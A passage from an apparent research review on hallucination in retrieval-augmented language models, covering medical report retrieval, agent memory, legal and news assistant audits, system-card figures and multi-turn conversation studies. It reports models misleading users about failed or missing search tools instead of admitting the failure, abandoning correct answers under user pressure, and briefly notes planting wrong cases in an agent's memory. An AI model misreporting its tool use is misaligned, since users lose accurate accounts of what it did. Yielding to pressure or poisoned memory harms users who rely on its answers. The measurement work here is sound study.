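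*Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval* (Liang, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers gave BiomedCLIP extra training that included telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones, and normal and abnormal X-rays then formed clearer clusters. More training with BiomedCLIP's original objective had brought no improvement.

The search may have done little better than random selection at finding normal matches for normal patients. If half of the stored reports were normal and the search picked three at random, the chance of getting at least one abnormal report would be 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, or 24 to 25 of the 28 patients. If only 28% of the stored reports were normal, as in the test images, about 27 of the 28 would get one. Adding more normal reports to the archive might therefore have reduced the problem.

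A common precaution is to discard retrieved material that scores below a similarity threshold. Idoko and colleagues sorted the X-rays into four equal groups by the similarity score of each X-ray's best match.

| Similarity of the best match | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a retrieval-induced hallucination | 80% | 80% | 60% | 84% |

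A similarity threshold that accepted only the top half of matches would have left a hallucination rate of 72%, hardly better than the overall 76%. Accepting only the top quarter would have raised it to 84%. With 25 X-rays in each group, the differences between groups could easily be chance, but nothing in the table suggests that closer matches came with fewer hallucinations. All the best matches scored between 0.860 and 0.979, so the score barely distinguished them.

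A threshold would also let through near-copies, such as the refund claim reported three weeks late, and DeepSeek copied the outcomes of this kind of case most. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any errors in it.

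### Filtering reports by diagnosis

If similar images do not guarantee similar diagnoses, a system could compare the diagnoses directly. Idoko and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of findings that a retrieved report shared with the patient by the number that appeared in either:

$$J = \frac{\text{findings in both}}{\text{findings in either}}$$

If the patient has edema and a collapsed lung, and the report lists edema and pneumonia, they share one finding out of three, so *J* is about 0.33.

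The researchers then calculated which reports the model would have received under several filters. In the table, coverage is the average share of a patient's true findings mentioned in the reports left after filtering.

| Filter | Reports kept, out of 3 | False findings left per patient | Coverage | Normal patients with no abnormal report left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% | 4 of 28 |
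| Most similar image only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 13 of 28 |
| *J* of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% | 28 of 28 |
| *J* of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% | 28 of 28 |
| No finding that the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0 | 27% | 28 of 28 |

Filtering the retrieved reports by agreement on diagnosis, with a threshold of 0.2, removed 61% of the false findings without reducing coverage. Keeping only the most similar image removed slightly fewer false findings and lost almost half the coverage. So the search had often returned useful reports alongside harmful ones, and agreement on diagnosis separated them much better than similarity did.

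However, this filter used the patient's true diagnoses, which no system has before someone reads the X-ray. Some of the improvement is automatic, because a filter that keeps reports with the right findings has to discard many wrong ones. The researchers also only counted findings in the filtered reports and didn't have the model write new reports. When they replaced the true diagnoses with LLaVA's own first attempt, coverage fell to 16%, because that attempt missed most of the findings.

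A practical version would need a separate program to predict the diagnoses. *AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. A trained detector marks suspected lesions, and the search gives priority to past reports whose findings match the detector's exactly. If several of the most similar X-rays share another finding, the system adds it to the search in case the detector missed it. That step could let errors back in, because the X-rays most similar to a normal one are often abnormal.

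In *MARCH*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) also used predicted diagnoses to choose some of the past reports that their chest CT system retrieved. One model drafted each new report, and GPT-4.1 revised it using the retrieved ones. Revision raised F1 from 0.219 to 0.332, and using several reviewers over several rounds raised it to 0.399. Lin and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4.1 could have improved the drafts without the retrieved reports.

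They didn't count copied findings either, and their prompt may have encouraged copying. They told GPT-4.1 to find and resolve discrepancies between the draft and the retrieved reports, but reports on two different patients can differ without either being wrong. Of the abnormalities in the final reports, 49.5% matched the radiologist's, compared with 42.3% for the best competing system. The gain in F1 therefore didn't come at the expense of precision, but many false findings remained.

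### Checking cases before storing them

Filtering during a search can't correct a wrong record, but a system that stores its own answers can check each one before adding it to the archive. Xiong and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. Their agents answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network.

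| Success rate (%) | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting archive | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store every answer | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store answers that a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store answers that match the true one | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was the worst policy on all three tasks, though the difference was negligible on the last. Having a model check answers before they were stored helped with health records, but in driving the model approved enough bad answers that the agent would have done better to store nothing. Comparing answers with the true ones worked best on all three tasks but, like PRIM's feedback, it requires knowing the correct answers.

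Correcting an archive afterward is slow. When Bodner checked a random tenth of the archive with 30% errors, Jev regained 0.7 of the 7.0 points it had lost, about as expected from correcting a tenth of the errors. Checking the tenth that the search returned most often regained 1.0 point. An attacker can also mislead such a system by planting close copies of likely questions with wrong outcomes.

Many agents store general lessons, such as a rule that a certain kind of claim always qualifies, as well as records of individual cases. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a wrong lesson leaves behind the records of every task the agent carried out while following it, and that the agent can later draw the same lesson from those records. They tested agents on household, shopping and science tasks. In seven of nine combinations of model and task,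 agents that stored both lessons and records did worse than agents that stored only records.

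## Audits of deployed products and developers' own measurements

In most of the experiments above, researchers built or configured the system, so they knew which documents the model received. The makers of the finished products that the public uses disclose little about this. Outsiders can ask such a product questions and check its answers, which shows how often the answers are misleading but rarely why.

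### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies have marketed retrieval to lawyers as a fix for invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its main rival, Thomson Reuters, said that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested those claims. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published it in 2025, but the tools' answers date from March to May 2024. The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't favor ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, some of them from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the place or date, such as whether employers in one federal court region must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were simple factual questions, and 22 rested on a false premise, such as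 a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research search large databases of cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and uncited correct answers as incomplete. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader relabeled 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed on 85.4% of them.

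| Answers to the 202 questions (%) | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65 | 42 | 20 |
| Incomplete | 18 | 25 | 62 |
| Hallucinated | 17 | 33 | about 17 |
| Hallucinated, as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers | 21 | 44 | about 46 |

Closed-book GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three products hallucinated less often, but the last row shows that Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low because it seldom gave a full answer. Magesh and colleagues found that when Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

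The baseline prompt also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. The researchers told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages answers such as "I don't know", while the products were free to refuse.

Answer length accounts for some of the gap in error rates between Lexis+ AI, whose answers averaged 219 words, and Westlaw, whose answers averaged 350. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its usual rate per word, roughly 26% of its answers would have contained an error, which would have closed about half of the gap.

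LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real opinion written by another judge. Most of the published examples are content-grounding failures like this one. Westlaw credited the US Supreme Court with a rule about fraudulent loans when the Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described Missouri's ban on camping on state land as law and cited the decision that struck it down.

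Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any that its database marks as bad law. If so, a lawyer reading the answer sees neither the citation nor the warning that the case is bad law.

Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinations by probable cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search therefore seems likely to help Lexis+ AI more. But the researchers had to infer the causes from the answers, because they couldn't see which passages the models had received.

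Agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations. LLRX nevertheless presents it as one of the most dangerous patterns, citing this study among others.

### Newer tests of legal tools

LexisNexis released a second generation of its product soon after these tests, so the 2024 rates don't describe what lawyers use now. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested both platforms' newer features for surveying the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and checked the answers against a compilation by US Department of Labor attorneys.

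Westlaw was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, on questions where always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI made the opposite error, finding only 29% of the provisions. When asked whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, Westlaw wrongly said yes for 20 states, in some cases because it had misread laws about child support.

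Westlaw's errors here are mostly content-grounding failures, while those of Lexis+ AI are mostly omissions. Neither score is a hallucination rate. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave Lexis+ AI. The answer key was also faulty. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped develop, gave 181 "yes" answers that seemed wrong, but 135 of them identified provisions the government's attorneys had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues didn't rescore the commercial tools in full.

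They also found that Lexis+ AI could contradict itself. When they asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who ran only the 50-state survey would have seen no sign of this instability.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports more favorable results. In July 2025, Vals put 200 research questions from law firms to three smaller legal products and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, all higher than lawyers working without generative AI. For citing suitable authorities, the legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT.

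The scores don't quite support LLRX's conclusion that about one response in five contained an error, because graders gave partial credit and could mark answers down for omissions. The sample is also selective, because Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis+ AI appears in the results.

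### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a much larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and graded roughly 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and affected 31%. Major inaccuracies, including outdated facts and invented details, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

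The 45% figure is broader than a hallucination rate, since the journalists also marked down answers that lacked context or blurred opinion and fact. The 20% figure is closer to one. Web search should prevent outdated facts, but the audit didn't compare answers with and without search, so the assistants might have done even worse without it. Broadcasters also have a commercial interest in how AI companies use their journalism, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test. The answers are from 2025, several model generations ago.

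### Court filings

Vals counted more than 370 cases by October 2025 in which legal practitioners had used AI to prepare court submissions with invented citations or incorrect analysis. LLRX put the total at nearly 1,000 by February 2026, but that included people representing themselves, so comparing the two counts doesn't show how much the number grew. We can't calculate an error rate from either count, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. An increase could mean more errors, more use of AI or more judges checking.

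Such a record does show which errors get past the people responsible for catching them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in *U.S. v. Farris* that month, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. Lawyers had apparently used the tool after August 2025. One brief can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a professional database doesn't guarantee an error-free filing.

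Afane and colleagues say that most reported incidents involve consumer chatbots, not legal research products. This may partly be because an invented case is easier to notice than a content-grounding failure, in which the cited case doesn't support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) notes that recent incidents mix both kinds of error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described content-grounding failures as a frequent problem with the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants. For example, an assistant asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity might give a plausible answer but cite a case that doesn't support it.

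### Developers' own figures

A developer can measure errors on the questions its users ask, which outsiders can't. OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims on ChatGPT traffic were incorrect when browsing was on, compared with 12.7% for o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses, compared with 22.0% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3 (7.2 and 7.7), so its error rates weren't lower merely because it wrote less.

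According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them. People who checked the same claims agreed with 75% of the grader's verdicts. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. Still, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large relative to a measured rate below 5%. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either figure, provided the grader makes similar errors on both.

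The card has no matching figures for ChatGPT traffic with browsing off, but it includes results on public test questions. In OpenAI's chart for requests for biographies and other long factual answers, about 1% or less of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong with browsing on, compared with about 5% of o3's. The card also reports a more than fivefold gap between the two models with browsing off.

The effect of search is clearer on SimpleQA. Without web access, GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly. Fan and colleagues found that the same model with search answered 95.1% correctly, which leaves at most 4.9% wrong. The two results come from separate tests, but differences between the tests are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

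Search can also fail outright. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, o3 misled the user instead of admitting the problem in 61% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which a task calls for a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI ran this test without the instructions it normally adds to discourage such behavior, so users should encounter it less often.

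OpenAI's recent system cards now test models on difficult conversations instead of typical ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, used three sets: conversations with many factual claims, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each set. For Astra, OpenAI used the flagged conversations to measure how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

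Tests built from flagged conversations also tend to favor a new model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made of the first model's errors, the first would fail almost every question and the second about one in ten, though neither is better overall. The flags for Astra's test came from users of OpenAI's earlier models in general, so the size of this effect is unknown. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably misses many cases where a cited source is real but doesn't support the claim.

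### Why the rates differ so much

The two models with search results on HalluHard averaged hallucination rates of 30% and 38%, several times GPT-5 Thinking's 4.5% on ChatGPT traffic. Much of that gap comes from HalluHard's deliberately hard questions. HalluHard also penalizes true claims that cite the wrong source, while OpenAI's grader looked for factual errors. The choice of questions matters even within law. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions in an earlier Stanford study that LLRX describes, 15 points more than in the study by Magesh and colleagues, though the versions of the model differed too.

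Hallucination rates also depend on whether claims or answers are counted. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analyzed eight laboratory systems that answer questions about European privacy law and a national civil code. One system combined keyword search with GPT-5. On privacy law, 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, because its answers averaged about 18 claims. Half of the 30 faulty answers contained only one hallucinated claim.

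The same arithmetic applies to ChatGPT. If 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims are wrong and the errors fall at random among responses with seven or eight claims each, about 29% of responses contain at least one error. OpenAI's figure for responses is much lower, at 4.8%, mainly because OpenAI counted only major errors, though errors that cluster in a few responses would also reduce it.

| Test | What counts | Judge | Rate |
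|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking on ChatGPT traffic, browsing on (OpenAI) | Incorrect claims | Language model | 4.5% |
| The same responses | Responses with a major error | Language model | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 with keyword search on privacy law (Das and colleagues) | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Automated claim check | 1.5% |
| The same answers | Answers with at least one such claim | Automated claim check | 20.1% |
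| Lexis+ AI, 2024 (Magesh and colleagues) | Answers with a false statement or unsupportive source | Researchers | 17% |
| News assistants, 2025 (the broadcasters' audit) | Answers with a major inaccuracy | Journalists | 20% |

The last column's figures for OpenAI's chatbot and Lexis+ AI are based on different questions, definitions and judges, so they don't show that the chatbot was about four times as reliable.

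### What audits can't show about cause

None of these audits switched retrieval off in the product under test. Lexis+ AI may have beaten Westlaw because of its search engine, its language model, its shorter answers or its developer's instructions about when to decline. The products also change without notice, and Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's responses shift during testing. In OpenAI's comparison, browsing was on for both o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, so the fall from 12.7% to 4.5% doesn't measure what search contributed. It reflects a better model, which may include better use of search.

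In a randomized trial by Daniel Schwarcz and others, summarized by LLRX, 127 law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI (a commercial legal tool that uses RAG), with OpenAI's o1-preview and no retrieval, or with no AI. Students produced about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as with no AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Randomization rules out the possibility that more careful students chose the better tool. But Vincent AI and o1-preview differ in much more than retrieval, so the trial is stronger evidence for choosing Vincent AI over o1-preview than for concluding that retrieval reduces hallucinations.

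## Simulated conversations: whether answers stay accurate and consistent over many turns

Most of those audits graded one answer at a time. Researchers study longer conversations mainly by having a second language model play the user, which lets them run the same conversation many times and change one thing about it.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the appliance maker's parts coverage lasts 36 months. Its chatbot could tell a customer this correctly, then contradict itself three replies later by saying that coverage ended after 24. It could fail to use a fact the customer gave, for example by advising them to call their installer after they said they had installed the machine themselves. Or it could give the wrong figure of 24 months at the start and repeat it in every later reply.

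A chatbot that keeps repeating the same wrong figure would score perfectly on a test that measures only consistency. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, built tests of this kind for language models that play patients, students and chat partners. A judge model checks each line against the character's description and against everything the character has said before. It also checks whether the beliefs implied by the conversation still match the description. Training on these scores cut inconsistency by more than 55%. None of the scores compares a line with facts about the outside world, which is reasonable for an invented patient, but the same training could teach a warranty chatbot to repeat its mistakes.

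Contradictions are also hard to detect automatically. Rathore, Aneesh and Singh (2026), in *Temporal Graph Network*, trained a small program to sort conversations by type of hallucination. It scored 0.66 out of 1 for reasoning errors but 0.02 for incoherence, partly because its training data contained few incoherent conversations.

### Errors that add up and errors that spread

The arithmetic for ten claims in one answer also applies to ten replies in a conversation. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of containing an error, all ten are correct in about 60% of conversations, and an average of 0.5 replies per conversation contain an error.

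With self-conditioning, one error makes later errors more likely. Suppose the chance of an error is 5% until the first one occurs and 30% in every reply after that. All ten replies in a conversation are correct 60% of the time, the same as with a constant 5% error rate, because the rate rises only after the first error. But the average number of errors doubles to about one, and the tenth reply is wrong 14% of the time. The extra errors all fall in the 40% of conversations that would have had at least one error anyway.

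Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in the later turns of HalluHard's three-answer conversations on law, research and medicine, where the models had to cite sources. The rates fell in coding, probably because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function, which gave the models fewer chances to make things up.

They also counted how many wrong references from the first answer to a research question reappeared later. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. Across all seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references reappeared, or about 7%. None of the models had web search.

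These repeats can explain only a small part of the rise. If later answers contained about as many wrong references as the first ones, repeats would make up a few percent of them. A model can also build new errors on an old one without citing it again, and this count excludes those errors. But some repeats may be unrelated to the context, since a model that learned a wrong citation in training could produce it in any conversation. Fan and colleagues didn't ask the later questions again without the history, so the rise may have come from harder follow-up questions.

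### A planted error in conversations about images

In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted an error in each of 2,000 six-turn conversations about photographs and tested 11 models on them. The first two questions ask about things in the picture. The third assumes something false, such as an object that isn't there. The fourth refers back to the false detail with a word like "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from that detail. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again.

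| Correct answers (%) | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3: false premise | Turn 4: refers back | Turn 5: draws a conclusion | Turn 6: look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60 | 33 | 57 | 27 | 9 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 35 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 37 | 61 | 59 | 65 | 76 |
| Seed-1.6 | 66 | 38 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 78 |

Eight of the 11 models were below 20% accuracy by the fifth turn. GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 stayed much more accurate, so such a steep drop isn't inevitable. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the planted error, because the questions differ from turn to turn and accuracy had already fallen at the second turn, before any error was planted. GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own.

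The errors clustered in particular conversations. Seed-1.6 answered the third, fourth and fifth questions all correctly in 41.7% of conversations. If its errors had been independent, the figure would have been 0.69 × 0.64 × 0.63, or about 28%. Either self-conditioning or hard-to-read photographs would produce such clusters.

The recovery in the last turn matters for retrieval because the photograph was available throughout, much like a retrieved document that stays in the context. Most models gave it too little weight until the user pointed them back to it. Jiang and colleagues also tried strengthening the image's influence inside the model, which raised the fifth-turn accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 3.15% to 3.50%.

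### Changing an answer without new information

A model can also abandon a correct answer when the user questions it. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked multiple-choice questions and then sent the same short message nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". On mathematics questions, "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 40.7% to 30.1% at its worst turn, and "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1 nano's from 31.5% to 19.1%. When the researchers repeated the question without these messages, Gemini's accuracy changed by less than three points, so the messages seem to have caused most of its drop.

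In a related test, the question was also reworded each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 80.4% to 50.0% when the message began with "You are wrong", but GPT-4o, on an easier set of questions, fell only from 89.5% to 84.1%. All these models are old, and most are small.

On a very hard set of questions, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose by about two points under the same pressure, from roughly 10%. He and colleagues explain both results with a simple model of switching. If a model changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability *p*<sub>TF</sub> and a wrong answer to a right one with probability *p*<sub>FT</sub>, its accuracy settles at

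$$\text{Acc}_\infty = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}$$

If a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one 10% of the time and a wrong answer to a correct one 5% of the time, its accuracy moves toward one third as the question is repeated. Asking again therefore helps a model that starts at 10% accuracy, but makes one that starts at 80% less accurate.

Earlier answers can shift later ones even when nobody questions them. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a piece of code was ready for release. Each question came either at the start of a conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts on other items. Those items were clear-cut, so the earlier verdicts were presumably right. They still changed the model's usual verdict in 15% of the combinations tested. The average shift was about 5 percentage points, and 5 earlier verdicts had as much effect as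 50. The shift was about 13 points where a model's verdicts had varied most without a history, compared with 4 where it had always given the same verdict.

The study is good evidence that a history changes verdicts, but the direction of the change is unclear. Temkit describes a shift toward "no" that is strongest after a run of "no" verdicts. But by the study's definition, the negative scores after such a run would mean that the models said "no" less often. A follow-up test on two small models also found that both kinds of history raised the probability of "yes".

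An appliance maker that ran a day's claims through one conversation to save money would face this problem most on borderline claims. Yao and colleagues found a similar problem when a borderline refund request appeared among retrieved cases rather than earlier turns.

### The same task in one message or several

The failure researchers have measured most thoroughly is losing track of what the user said. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that normally come in one message and split them across several. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time in later messages.

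The researchers tested 15 models on 600 tasks of six kinds, ten times each. Each task had three versions: the original message, a single message listing all its pieces, and a conversation in which GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has nothing left to reveal. The model can therefore make several attempts in a conversation, but only one in the other versions.

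| GPT-4.1's score (out of 100) | Code | Database queries | Software commands | Mathematics | Table captions | Summaries with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 96.6 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 54.6 | 26.5 |
| All the pieces in a list | 88.7 | 86.5 | 98.5 | 89.7 | 54.4 | 26.8 |
| Spread over turns | 72.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 | 70.7 | 28.6 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores with the list were 95% of those with the original message, so splitting the task lost little information. Spreading the pieces over turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even spreading them over two messages lowered scores. Translation was an exception, because the models could translate each new pair of sentences without revising the earlier ones.

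Laban and colleagues divide the loss into lost ability and lost reliability. For each task, they measure ability by the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the model's best attempt, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. For example, two models could both average 60. If one always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four, its ability is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If the other solves each task in six of its ten attempts, its ability is 100, because its best attempts solve every task, and its unreliability is also 100.

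Spreading the task over several turns lowered ability by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%. The models could mostly still do the tasks, but users could no longer count on them to. Removing randomness from the choice of tokens, by setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user, didn't help much. Unreliability was still about 30 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3 and 7 points when the whole task came in one message. Small differences in wording can still occur at that setting, and an early one can change the rest of the conversation.

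The transcripts suggest several causes. The models proposed full solutions too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on those first attempts, wrote overly long replies, and paid too little attention to what the user said in the middle of the conversation. The study graded solutions and didn't count hallucinations, but an assumption presented as fact is a hallucination. For example, a warranty chatbot invents a fact about the customer if it decides that a technician installed the machine when no one has yet said who did.

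Laban and colleagues think models probably do worse in real conversations, because their simulated user always eventually provides everything the model needs. But a real user might also object to a wrong assumption, while the simulated user only supplied the next piece of information. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Retrieval in the middle of a conversation

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 with retrieval added. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B and several older ones, but not the largest current models. They split 750 questions that require several facts across messages. For example, one message might say that a show was created by the voice actor for the cartoon character Glenn Quagmire, so the system has to identify the actor before it can find the show. They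 ran 1.5 million conversations with seven search methods and a closed-book condition.

The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and the best attempt in each conversation counts.

| Average score (out of 100) | Whole question at once | Spread over turns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 23.0 | 19.0 | 17% |
| Retrieval, searching with all the user's messages so far | 43.6 | 38.5 | 12% |
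| Retrieval, searching with the latest message only | 43.6 | 36.5 | 16% |

Retrieval added 20.6 points when the question came all at once and 19.5 when it was spread over turns and the search used every message. It helped almost as much in conversation, but performance still dropped when the question was spread out. As in the original experiment, the drop was mostly in reliability, with unreliability rising by 47% and ability falling by only 1.9 points.

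Even in the closed-book condition, the losses are much smaller than the 39% Laban and colleagues found. This is probably largely because short factual answers leave less to revise than a program does, and newer models may explain some of the difference. Models also differed in ways their single-message scores did not predict. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both conditions but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7.

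Part of the loss came from the search. A standard keyword search found 45.6% of the passages needed when given the original question, but only 18.6% when given the same facts as a list of conversational remarks. Searching again at each turn raised the total to 35.3%. Three of the methods first have a language model pick out the names or key terms in the user's message. Rephrasing lowered these methods' scores by 1.4 to 2.8 points, compared with 7.1 to 11.7 for the other four.

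Some of the loss remained even when the search succeeded. Over a whole conversation, searches using the latest message found 61.0% of the necessary passages, compared with 56.7% for a search using the full question, yet the answers were worse. Among cases where both versions retrieved every necessary passage, answers in the conversations still scored 11.6 points lower.

Handa and Azad conclude that the models fail to combine evidence from different turns, but the study's design may be partly responsible. According to their formulas, each reply is based on the earlier messages and only the passages from the latest search. A passage found in the second turn may therefore be gone by the fourth, except for whatever the model wrote about it. Keeping useful passages in the context might recover some of the loss, though it would also give the model more text to misread.

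### Follow-up questions and changing evidence

Many follow-up questions work poorly as search queries because they leave out context from earlier turns. If the dishwasher customer asks "What if I use it in my café?", the message mentions neither a dishwasher nor a warranty. A language model can rewrite it as a question that stands alone, such as "Does the dishwasher warranty cover use in a café?" *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition for conversational RAG, describes rewriting as the dominant approach.

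Including the earlier messages in the search is simpler, but whether it helps depends on the conversation. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) tracked retrieval quality by turn on eight sets of conversations. Quality declined on two sets in which the topic tends to switch and improved on two in which it stays the same. On the other four, it barely changed over the first five turns. The study recommends checking how similar the new question is to the earlier messages before including them in the search.

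The competition is based on MTRAG, a 2025 benchmark of 110 human-written conversations divided into 842 tasks. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), another entry, notes that even strong systems struggle to stay coherent and faithful to their sources in the benchmark's late turns. The competition scores the search alone, answers written from passages already known to be right, and the two steps together, so researchers can tell whether a system failed to find the evidence or failed to use it.

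A successor, *MTRAG-UN* (2026), adds banking and telecommunications and focuses on hard cases. Its 666 tasks include questions that the documents can't answer, questions that leave out something important, and follow-ups that depend on earlier turns. Both search engines and language models still do poorly on them. If a customer asks only "Is it covered?", the model may need to ask for details, but a model trained to answer at once will fill them in itself.

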